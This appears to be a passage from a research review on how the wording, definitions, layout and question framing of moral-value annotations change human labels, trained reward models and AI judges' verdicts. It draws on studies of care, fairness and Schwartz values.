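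Ziems and colleagues take the results as evidence that their set of labels is consistent and useful. The scores do show that the labels follow patterns a model can learn. But a reward model trained on such labels would learn the majority's reading of a vague definition as readily as a reading everyone shared, and a high test score wouldn't show which it had learned. People did outscore the classifier, 82.9 to 76.0, at judging whether a reply agrees with a rule, which depends less on what a value's name means.

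The low human score for sanctity doesn't prove that its definition is worse than the one for care, because sanctity is rare in the corpus and random guessing gets a lower F1 on rare labels. Assigning a label at random, at its true rate, gives an F1 of about 10 if the label applies to 10% of rules and about 50 if it applies to half.

Developers still build on these labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, used 23,600 examples from the corpus to fine-tune small language models. To create the training text, they gave another language model the definitions and the human labels and asked it to explain why those labels fit. An annotator's debatable choice can therefore reach the new model with a confident justification attached. (How models respond to definitions in their prompts is a subject for a later section.)

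Written definitions don't remove disagreement, even when annotators can consult them throughout. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), twelve people labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, with two people per text. They had a guide with definitions and examples, and had to choose one of Schwartz's ten values for each text. The two people chose the same value for 62.4% of texts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.582. This matches $(0.624-0.1)/(1-0.1)$, the result if chance alone would produce agreement on about one text in ten.

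Agreement on ordinary text would probably be lower, because Chetvergov and colleagues chose texts on which two language models had already agreed, which favours clear cases. But a text can express two values at once, and the forced choice counts people as disagreeing even if they see the same two values and differ only on which comes first. For 95% of texts, at least one of the two people agreed with the models' shared choice.

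The study analysed the confusions of twenty language models, not those of the twelve people. The models saw the ten names without definitions. They labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In the cases that Chetvergov and colleagues examined closely, models took concern for everyone to be kindness between individuals. The models also tended to read conformity as security and tradition as conformity, and they confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions. In 50.9% of all errors, they chose a value next to the correct one in Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected from their general labelling habits.

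The confusion between universalism and benevolence matters for a care reward because "care" doesn't specify whose welfare counts. A chatbot might advise someone to use their influence to get a sick cousin ahead of strangers on a waiting list. This advice is caring towards the cousin but not the strangers, and neither definition of care in the table above settles whether it counts as caring overall.

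### Changing the labels on the same texts

Two large collections of social media posts label fairness differently. In the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 23 trained annotators labelled 35,108 tweets with the five original foundations. In the Reddit corpus, 27 trained annotators labelled 17,886 comments, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness and an extra label, "thin morality", for moral concerns that fit no foundation. Comparing the two collections can't isolate the effect of splitting fairness, because the texts and the annotators also differ. The cleanest way to test a definition would be to have the same people label the same texts under two versions of it.

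*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) relabelled the Reddit comments without having anyone reread them. To match other datasets, it merged equality and proportionality back into fairness, and counted a comment as positive for fairness if at least one annotator had chosen either label. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) assigns a label only if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it.

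If one of four annotators marks a comment as equality, another marks it as proportionality and the other two mark neither, the original rule gives the comment neither label. The new rule, which merges the two labels, makes it a positive example of fairness. The comment could argue that equal pay is unfair to hard workers, and the new rule would still count both marks as evidence for the same label, although the two annotators disagreed about the comment's subject. Merging the labels also can't show how people would have answered under a different definition.

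Developers can merge separate equality and proportionality labels later, as was done for Mformer, but they can't recover the distinction from a single fairness label. Training a separate reward for each from the Twitter corpus would therefore require new annotations. A project that isn't sure which idea of fairness it wants would do better to collect both labels.

### Poor definitions or real disagreement?

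*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports low to moderate agreement between annotators on the Twitter corpus, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity (which other projects call sanctity). It suggests that these foundations are more subjective, and models each annotator's views instead of treating their differences as errors. If that is right, a reward model trained on the majority label discards real moral views. But annotators may instead disagree because they understood the definitions differently, and modelling each annotator's views would then preserve misunderstandings.

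Choosing a foundation isn't the same as making a moral judgement, which is a problem for the subjectivity reading. Two people can both condemn sharing a patient's records, yet one may file the rule under authority and the other under care. An agreement statistic counts this as a disagreement, so low agreement on foundation labels is weak evidence of moral disagreement. High agreement doesn't rule out moral disagreement either, since two people in the bonus example can agree that the question concerns fairness and still reach opposite verdicts on the equal split.

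Agreement figures can also be lower because a label is rare. If two annotators read 100 comments, both mark the same two as purity, and each marks three more that the other leaves out, they agree on 94 comments. Their kappa is only 0.37, because two people who rarely use a label would agree on most comments by chance. If each applied the label to half the comments, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* reports both ordinary kappa and a version that adjusts for this, and notes that purity, loyalty and proportionality are rare in its data.

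Studies that ask for verdicts provide better evidence of moral disagreement. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "cancelling", annotators reached an average alpha of 0.501 when judging stance but only 0.222 when judging acceptability. This gap is consistent with people mostly agreeing on what a text expresses but disagreeing about whether it is acceptable, though annotators may also have understood "acceptable" differently. The study also measured annotators' moral foundations and found no significant relationship between these and their gender, age or stakeholder type. Recruiting a balanced mix of ages and genders may therefore not produce a balanced mix of moral views.

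The task that a project sets its workers can also hide moral disagreement. Forbes and colleagues asked workers to rate how good or bad an action was according to a rule, even if they disagreed with the rule, and to estimate separately how many people would share that judgement. If workers agreed closely on the rating, that would show that they understood the rule, not that they accepted it. The care classifier that Dognin and colleagues trained on those ratings therefore learned the verdicts of whoever wrote the rules.

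*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides a parallel that supports the view that poor wording is to blame. The paper re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written scoring criteria for moral dilemmas. It found that 44% of the human-written sets of criteria failed the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them to meet that requirement raised language models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Even when a human-written criterion and a model-written one made the same moral point about the same response, the AI judge was less likely to mark the human-written one as met.

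This is good evidence that experts can agree on a moral point and still word it in ways that change a score. The parallel is limited because an AI judge applied the criteria, and human annotators might have understood the original wording better. More general criteria may also be easier to meet, so the higher scores don't by themselves show that the new wording was more accurate.

Both explanations probably hold, for different parts of the annotation. Disagreement about which foundation fits a rule looks mostly like a problem of definitions, because two careful projects drew the boundaries so differently. Disagreement about whether an action is good is harder to attribute to wording. Fairness involves both kinds of disagreement. Rewriting the definition until annotators agree can help with disagreement about foundations, but may only hide disagreement about whether an action is good. If the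 instructions define fairness as equal shares, every annotator can label the €500 split as fair, including those who think Mira should have got more.

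## Do different annotation questions and instructions produce different models?

Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and order of questions can change people's answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, even though forbidding something and not allowing it amount to the same thing. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites this example and an earlier finding that opinion questions are more sensitive to such effects than factual ones. A likely reason is that people often already know a fact when asked about it, but may form an opinion only while reading the question. Moral annotation is open to the same problem because it asks people for opinions about texts they have never seen before.

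Wording that changes annotators' answers doesn't always produce a different model. If a new wording only makes people answer more carelessly, a model trained on enough examples may still rank texts in much the same order. The most useful experiments therefore train a separate model on the answers to each wording.

### The same definitions in different layouts

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested whether the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels. When annotators judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, they marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. When each question had its own screen, they marked 46.6% if the hate speech question came first and 39.3% if it came second. Order made little difference to offensive language, which annotators marked in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4%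 when it came second.

Kern and colleagues, a team that includes everyone from the earlier study, then tested whether such differences affect the models. They took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection, recruited 917 annotators in the United States and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Every tweet received three annotations in each layout. The table gives the share of annotations that applied each label.

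| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

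The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one label and moved on, or they may have focused too much on the difference between the labels because they saw them side by side. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The definitions may have contributed too. The tutorial defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but also included a tweet that counted as both. Annotators who remembered the definition had a reason to choose only one label.

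When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came in the second round. Fatigue is one possible cause. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a later study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. If annotators making moral judgements behave the same way, they will judge the last replies in a batch a little more leniently than the first.

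Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small, older language model, separately on the labels from each layout. They trained on 2,250 tweets, tested on 750, and averaged performance over ten runs. Agreement between the models' predictions, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.679 to 0.901 for offensive language and from 0.751 to 0.839 for hate speech.

These figures are hard to interpret because two models would disagree somewhat even if their annotators had used the same layout, and Kern and colleagues don't report by how much. The four models trained on the other layouts provide a rough baseline. They agreed with one another on offensive language at 0.861 or higher, although different people had labelled their training data. The one-screen model agreed with them at only 0.679 to 0.754. Putting both labels on one screen therefore probably changed the model's predictions about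 offensive language, while the order of the questions mattered much less. The hate speech results show no such pattern, so ordinary differences between annotators might explain them.

The models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. If the model trained on one-screen labels had learned a different idea of offensive language, it should have predicted one-screen test labels better than the other models did, but it didn't. Perhaps the one-screen annotators had much the same idea of offensive language as the others and ticked the box less often.

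Alpha falls if one model says "yes" less often than another, even if both rank the tweets in the same order. That difference would matter less for a reward model, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the policy. The five layouts had little effect on how well the models ranked tweets. Kern and colleagues also measured how often each model scored an offensive tweet above an inoffensive one, and this ranged from 0.846 to 0.866 across the layouts.

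Annotators saw the same definitions in every layout, so the experiment can't show the effect of rewording a definition. It does show that a comparison of two definitions should use the same layout for both, because a difference caused by layout could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of wording.

### Describing a text or judging it

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) changed the question itself. They wrote four short codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which counted as a violation. For example, a comment broke the forum guidelines if it was threatening, used obscene language or was negative about a sensitive characteristic such as race or religion.

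One group of annotators answered a factual question about each feature, such as whether a comment contained obscene language, without seeing the code. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the code, decided whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Since the code defined a violation entirely by the three features, both methods should have led to the same verdicts. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item under each method.

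People who gave a verdict directly were more lenient than those who answered factual questions. The factual questions led to items being labelled as violations 15 to 20 percentage points more often for meals and dogs, and under 8 points more often for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. In most settings, the choice of method affected the items people disagreed about more than the clear cases, but this wasn't true of comments.

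Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. They also tested other explanations. The difference remained when they told the factual group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. On a subsample, they compared asking about violating the code with asking about complying with it, which is the study's nearest equivalent to "forbid" and "allow". The answers didn't differ significantly, so reversing a question doesn't always change them, although a subsample could miss a small effect.

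Part of the gap may come from the way the researchers combined the factual answers. If people wrongly report an absent feature 5% of the time, combining their answers to three independent questions would wrongly label $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%, of acceptable items as violations, compared with 5% for a single question with the same error rate. This can't explain the whole gap, because people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

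Recruitment is another weakness. All the annotators came from one crowdsourcing platform, and the researchers filled the conditions in successive batches instead of assigning each person at random. However, the gap remained after they controlled for demographic differences.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted more false violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as they would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, training on direct verdicts instead of factual labels raised accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger language model raised it by 2.12%. But results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some tests found no significant difference.

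The test counted direct verdicts as correct, which favoured the models trained on them, so it doesn't prove that verdicts are better labels for every purpose. But the factual models predicted more violations, just as the factual labels contained more, which shows that the effect of the question persisted after training.

### "Does this reply involve harm?" or "Is this reply wrong?"

A project on care could ask annotators whether a reply involves harm and give it a bad score if they say yes, which is the kind of conversion Balagopalan and colleagues tested. Or it could ask whether the reply is wrong. Dognin and colleagues' reward models are closer to the second approach, because the underlying ratings measured how good or bad an action was.

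Harm and wrongness have different meanings, unlike a feature and a violation in the experiment. A chatbot may advise someone to end an unhappy relationship, which will hurt the partner, yet many people would see nothing wrong with the advice. Some of the difference between answers to the two questions would therefore come from this difference in meaning. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest there could be a further difference, because people may be less willing to call a reply wrong than to say it has the feature that would make it wrong.

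Suppose 95% of annotators approve of a bland reply under either question, but 70% approve of the advice to end the relationship when asked about wrongness and 50% when asked about harm. A classifier that fits these answers scores the bland reply 0.25 higher than the advice under the wrongness question and 0.45 higher under the harm question. If $\beta=0.1$ and the starting model favours neither reply, the ideal policy gives the bland reply about 12 times as often as the advice under the wrongness question and 90 times as often under the harm question. The harm question would therefore make the policy more cautious.

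This happens because the question affects one reply and not the other. In the meal results, disputed items changed more than clear ones, which suggests that a question can change the gaps between scores. The comment results provide weaker support, although comments are more like chatbot replies.

### Annotators' own views or a written standard

Depending on the instructions, annotators give their own opinion or apply someone else's standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that handles more than two annotators.

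| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond the question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators with the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal views. Röttger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in which posts the two groups disagreed about, which suggests that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. Moral annotation projects that define care or fairness in a single sentence may therefore look standardised while annotators still apply their own standards. The experiment can't show which part of the detailed guidelines increased agreement.

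The guidelines seem to have changed how consistently people used the label more than how often they used it. The table implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of 67% to 72%, so the less common answer made up about 17% to 21% of the labels in every group. A developer who compared only these shares could easily miss the large difference in agreement.

Röttger and colleagues didn't train any models, but different annotation instructions would probably change a reward. Suppose 8 out of 20 annotators personally find a reply caring, but 19 out of 20 label it caring when they follow detailed guidelines. A classifier fitted to the first set of labels would give the reply 0.4, and one fitted to the second would give it 0.95. The first score estimates the share of people who find the reply caring, while the second estimates whether it meets the written standard.

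Röttger and colleagues consider it legitimate to use annotation either to record people's beliefs or to apply one standard consistently. They advise developers to choose one, because data collected without a clear choice serve neither purpose well. The Moral Integrity Corpus combines the two approaches, because workers had to learn the researchers' reading of the value labels but wrote the moral rules themselves.

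The choice between personal views and a written standard is separate from the choice between describing and judging. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both of Röttger's approaches ask people to describe a post, not to decide whether it breaks a policy. A project on care could therefore ask at least four different questions:

| | Annotator's own view | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Do you feel that this reply could hurt someone? | Does this reply involve harm as the guide defines it? |
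| Judge | Do you think this reply is wrong? | Does this reply break the guide's rule on care? |

A developer could put the label "care" on the answers to any of these questions, although they would probably produce different scores.

### Synonyms, definitions and examples

*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) includes something close to a test of paraphrases. Chiang and Lee asked crowd workers to mark the important words in 100 short film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions. Four versions of the instructions used vague wording. Workers had to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the known answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern in how these versions affected the number or kind of words that workers marked.

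Workers marked the smallest share of the text when Chiang and Lee gave them a more precise instruction, which was to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. Workers who saw long passages marked in the examples also marked longer passages themselves. The workers therefore responded to changes in the task, but they did not clearly respond to near-synonyms.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about moral terms. Annotators may treat "word" and "part" as interchangeable, but "caring" and "kind" can bring different situations to mind. The study was also small, and Chiang and Lee had selected reliable workers. Their failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that the wording had no effect.

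Instructions can also change verdicts by telling annotators what to take into account. Beck describes an earlier experiment in which annotators marked fewer statements as toxic when asked to consider a statement's dialect and its author's racial or ethnic background. Researchers collecting moral judgements face a similar choice when they decide whether to tell annotators who is asking the chatbot for advice. Frank criticism may seem cruel to someone recently bereaved but helpful to someone preparing for an interview.

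Examples in the instructions have a particularly strong effect when annotators write texts themselves. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for language understanding, most of which consist of questions that crowd workers wrote. In each set of instructions, they looked for the most common word pattern in the examples, such as questions that begin with "How long". On average, 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the collected data followed the pattern.

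The match might only mean that some questions are natural for a given task. To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten people to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. For a task about the duration of events, 68% of the questions used "how long" with examples and 38% without. For a task about identifying who or what a text refers to, 32% of the questions asked for a name with examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but both differences are large and suggest that the examples influenced the writers.

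Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets tested with both sizes of the language model T5, the smaller model scored an average of 16% lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger model scored 8% lower. Including both kinds of question in the training data narrowed the gaps to 10% and 3%. Some of the remaining gap may arise because questions without the pattern are harder.

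Examples in the instructions could affect datasets such as *Social Chemistry 101* and the Moral Integrity Corpus, whose workers wrote moral rules. If most examples of care concern physical injury, workers may write many rules about injury and few about neglect or humiliation. A reward model trained on those rules could then give unreliable scores to replies about neglect, even if the written definition of care includes neglect. If annotators only rate existing replies, the examples can't affect which texts are in the dataset, but they can still affect the ratings.

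### Choosing between two replies

The experiments above used labels for single items, but many reward models learn from comparisons between two replies. The effects of wording may be different for comparisons. If a stricter definition of care makes both replies look worse by the same amount, annotators will still prefer the same one. Label shares for single items can't show whether this happens.

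de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, provide some evidence about how people make such comparisons. They recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, with three people per pair. The text was blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, which allowed the researchers to record what people read. The instructions asked which reply was more helpful and were the same for everyone, so the study doesn't measure the effect of wording.

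Annotators tended to skip the later parts of replies and rarely went back to the prompt. They reread something in 54% of comparisons, and those who reread a reply tended to agree more with other annotators. If annotators read this way when they judge replies for care, they may miss a cruel remark at the end of a reply. A better definition wouldn't help, because they would still apply it to only part of the text.

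After choosing the more helpful reply, participants gave a reason for their choice. They could select greater accuracy, greater concision or less harm instead of helpfulness, so the form allowed for people judging one quality on the basis of another. Similarly, in a project with separate rewards for care and honesty, annotators asked which reply is more caring might choose the more honest one, and both rewards would then partly measure honesty.

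### How directly do these results apply to moral reward models?

None of these experiments gave annotators two wordings of a moral value's definition and trained a reward model on each set of answers. The table grades the evidence by how close the task is to moral judgement, how close the researchers' change is to a rewording, and whether they tested its effect on models.

| Study | What varied | Tested on models? | Relevance to moral reward models |
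|---|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Factual questions or a verdict | Yes | High for the choice of question, but the effect on labels was small for text |
| Kern and colleagues | Layout and order | Yes | Moderate: the task was subjective, but the definitions stayed the same |
| Röttger and colleagues | Question and amount of guidance | No | Moderate: the change was close to a change of definition |
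| Parmar and colleagues | Examples in the instructions | Partly: they split existing data by word pattern | Moderate when workers write moral rules, low when they only rate replies |
| Chiang and Lee | Near-synonyms, a precise definition and examples | No | Low: the wording test was close, but the task wasn't moral |
| de Langis and colleagues | Nothing in the instructions | No | Background on how people compare replies |

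The evidence that wording affects the reward model is strongest for changes that give annotators a different task, such as reporting a feature of a reply instead of judging the reply. A developer who replaces "is this reply wrong?" with "does this reply involve harm?" should expect a different reward model. A developer who replaces "protecting others from harm" with "keeping other people safe from harm" has much less reason to expect one. Chiang and Lee's result suggests that such a small change may do little, but their task didn't require moral judgements.

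## What happens when a model reads the value's name or definition itself?

When people label the training data, the definition of a value such as care affects the reward model only through the labels they choose. Developers can also put the definition in a model's input. The effect of rewording it then depends on which model receives it and at what stage.

### Where the definition goes

Let $d$ stand for the text, which may be a value label, a definition or a longer principle. Developers can arrange the scoring in three main ways:

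| Arrangement | How a reply gets its score | Effect of editing $d$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | $r_{\text{care}}(x,y)$, with one output per value | None |
| Text-conditioned reward model | $r(x,y,d)$, with the text in the input | Scores can change at once |
| AI judge as annotator | The judge labels training examples using $d$, and a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns from the labels | None until the developer relabels the data and retrains |

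A text-conditioned reward model learns from examples that include the text, whereas an AI judge is usually a general language model that follows a prompt. A developer can also skip the labelling stage and use the judge's score directly as the reward, so editing the prompt can change scores immediately. In all of these arrangements, a trained policy stays the same until the developer retrains it, because the policy does not normally receive $d$.

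A change in scores doesn't prove that a model uses the definition to tell replies apart. Suppose a text-conditioned model worked like this:

$$r(x,y,d)=f(x,y)+g(d)$$

Editing the definition would change $g(d)$ and therefore every score. But the gap between the scores of any two replies would still be $f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)$, so the ideal policy would be the same under every definition. For Mira and Tom's bonus, the model would rank an equal split and a split by merit in the same order whether the text defined fairness as equality or as proportionality. The definition matters for training only if it changes the gaps between scores.

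### Does a definition add anything to the name?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this by training three small language models on the Moral Integrity Corpus to name the moral foundations behind a rule of thumb. One version of the training text contained only the rule and the correct labels, while the other put Ziems and colleagues' definitions of all six foundations before them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and then with the definitions.

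| Model | 5,000 training examples | 10,000 | 23,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 43.3 → 56.7 | 49.5 → 46.9 | 48.1 → 56.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 47.5 → 65.9 | 34.9 → 50.5 | 53.2 → 68.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50.9 → 54.0 | 41.0 → 51.3 | 43.7 → 55.0 |

Definitions helped in eight of the nine settings, and the average gain across all nine was about 10 points. The individual figures are noisy. Without definitions, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 13 points when its training data doubled, then gained 18 when the data doubled again. Liu and colleagues report only the best of three runs for each setting. They kept only the 26% of examples on which all annotators had agreed, so the results are weak evidence about disputed cases.

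The same six definitions preceded every rule, so they gave the model no information about any particular rule. They may have helped it connect the label "sanctity" with cleanliness and purity. But the version without definitions also lacked a list of the six names, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the options. A third version with only the names would have separated these explanations.

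Training a model to apply the definitions helped much more than just giving it the definitions. For each rule, Liu and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek, write out the action, its likely consequence and why that consequence fits the definition of the correct foundation. The smallest model, trained on 5,000 of these explanations, reached 85.1%, compared with 56.7% for definitions alone. Ordinary step-by-step explanations gave only 52.1%, so longer training texts can't account for the difference. The study didn't remove the steps one at a time, so it's unclear how much linking the consequence to the definition contributed.

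Naming the right value without defining it did not reliably help models with moral verdicts. In another task, the models had to decide whether an annotator would agree with a chatbot's reply, disagree or be neutral. Adding the names of the correct foundations raised accuracy in four of nine settings and lowered it in five. However, half of the 18 scores were below the 33% expected from guessing. The models had apparently not learned the task, so the comparison can't show much about whether names help.

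### Definitions in a prompt

An AI judge usually gets its definition in a prompt, without further training. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, compared prompts for a refined, 19-value version of Schwartz's list. They asked four language models which values a sentence from a news article or political manifesto expresses. Two prompts gave only the values' names, one as an instruction to list the values and one as a question. Another prompt added a one-line definition of each value. The scores are F1 averaged over the 19 values, from 0 to 100.

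| Model | Names, as an instruction | Names, as a question | Names and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 10.6 | 10.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

The two prompts without definitions ask for nearly the same thing, so the difference between their scores, 0.4 to 3.0 points, is a rough measure of unwanted sensitivity to wording. Compared with the instruction, definitions raised three models' scores by 3.1 to 7.1 points and lowered Qwen's by 2.3. For those three models, adding definitions changed the score more than rephrasing the request did.

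But the definition prompt also asked which values a sentence "relates to", while the prompt without definitions asked for values "clearly expressed or implied". A sentence about border controls could relate to tradition without clearly expressing or implying it. The looser wording could lead a model to assign more labels and so find more of the rare values, which count as much as common ones in this average. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the definitions.

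All of these scores are low. A small classifier that Yeste and Rosso trained on the task reached 31.5 on the test set. Gemma and Ministral still scored below that when labelled examples were added to the definition prompt. Gemma reached 22.5 with twenty examples, and Ministral reached only 16.8, slightly below its score with no examples.

More explanation can also change how often a model uses a label without making it more accurate. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave the much larger Qwen2.5-72B definitions of all 19 values, then added a description of Schwartz's circle, including the expectation that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones usually conflict. The score barely changed, from 24.3 to 24.0, but the average number of values per sentence rose from 1.07 to 1.50. If a developer rewarded replies for these labels, many would score higher even though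 the model was no better at identifying which ones deserved it.

The same model scored only 21.5 on the same test sentences in Yeste and Rosso (2026), *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, again with a one-line definition of every value. The prompts asked for the answer in different formats, and the studies may have compressed the model differently to fit it into memory, so the 2.8-point difference isn't due to wording alone. It is still about as large as the gain Gemma got from definitions, which is a reason not to rely much on one prompt's score.

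### Relevant text or any text about values?

When adding definitions improves a model's results, the gain may come from their content or merely from the presence of words about values. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short entries that define the values, give annotation guidance or contrast neighbouring values. For each input, they added either the two entries closest to it in meaning or, as a control, two chosen at random.

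When the prompt contained only a single sentence, random entries raised the score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 0.8 points, and relevant entries raised it by a further 1.3. When the prompt also contained the whole document, random entries added only 0.1 points and relevant entries added another 2.0. Gemma received no training on the task and already had one-line definitions in its prompt, so more text about values in general helped little.

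The results were very different for DeBERTa, a small model that Yeste and Rosso trained on the task. Training it with random entries added 2.7 points, and choosing relevant entries added only 0.3 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model apparently learned from seeing the 58 entries repeatedly, largely regardless of which ones accompanied a given sentence.

This matters for text-conditioned reward models because they also learn from training examples that contain definitions. Such a model could become more accurate at scoring care without using the definition of care it is given, and it might then give the same scores after the definition is rewritten. Higher accuracy with definitions than without them therefore doesn't show that the model uses them. A developer would have to change the definition and check whether the ranking of replies changes in the right way.

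Relevant text can also make a model more likely to predict a value that the text mentions. In one test sentence, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better. DeBERTa correctly labelled the sentence as about following rules. When given an entry on societal security, it added that value too, although the human annotation didn't include it. An AI judge whose prompt defines only care might similarly find care in a reply that is mainly about honesty.

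### Reversing the criterion

A stronger test is to reverse the criterion and check whether the verdict changes with it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 health conversations, each with a chatbot's response and a criterion written by a clinician. A language model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to demand the opposite. An AI judge then marked the same response under both versions.

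| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Responses by Gemma | Responses by LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Criterion violated both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Criterion met both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Gemma and LLaMA wrote the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B judged all of them, so the difference between the columns reflects the responses rather than differences in judging ability.

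Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge often fails to follow its criterion. This may be right, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a response can violate both a criterion and its reversed version. Suppose the original criterion requires the chatbot to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing one. A response that only suggests drinking water violates both, so an accurate judge would give the same verdict under each. If the reversed version instead said "does not recommend seeing a doctor", the response would meet it, and an accurate judge would change its verdict.

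The researchers checked the reversals by hand, but they don't report how many were exact negations. The only clear errors are the rare cases in which the judge found both versions met, since a response can hardly recommend a doctor's visit and also advise against it. The many cases in which the judge found both versions violated could include careless verdicts, correct verdicts on responses that never mention the subject, or both.

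A companion experiment avoids most of this ambiguity by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to meet each criterion and one to violate it, and the same judge marked both. The judge got both right in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave the two responses the same verdict. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would get both right in 25% of pairs.

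If we count each verdict separately, the judge was right about 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 60% of those written to violate it. Some of the errors may have arisen because Mistral-7B didn't write the responses as instructed. Even so, the judge did poorly on criteria that are mostly more concrete than a definition of care.

Labels of this quality could still train a usable reward model if the errors were random. A classifier that fitted them perfectly would score a response that meets the criterion about 0.59 and one that violates it about 0.40. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model equally likely to produce either response, the ideal policy would produce the better one about 7 times as often. Systematic errors are more harmful. If the judge regularly missed cruelty in politely worded replies, the reward model would learn to miss it too, and more labels would only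 reinforce the error.

### Why a judge that ignores its criterion can look stable

When Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criterion given to their AI judge, 83% of its verdicts on Gemma's responses stayed the same. So if a developer rephrases the definition of care and 83% of a judge's verdicts don't change, that isn't necessarily a good sign.

A judge's stability under paraphrase is therefore a good sign only if its verdicts change when the meaning changes. Moral values allow a more natural test of this than reversal. Switching the definition of fairness from equality to proportionality should change the judge's verdict on the €500 split between Mira and Tom.

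Part of the definition's apparent effect may also be the same for every reply. Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without the response. On the main health data, the classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each kind of verdict) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria that led to negative verdicts tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not", "fail" and "should".

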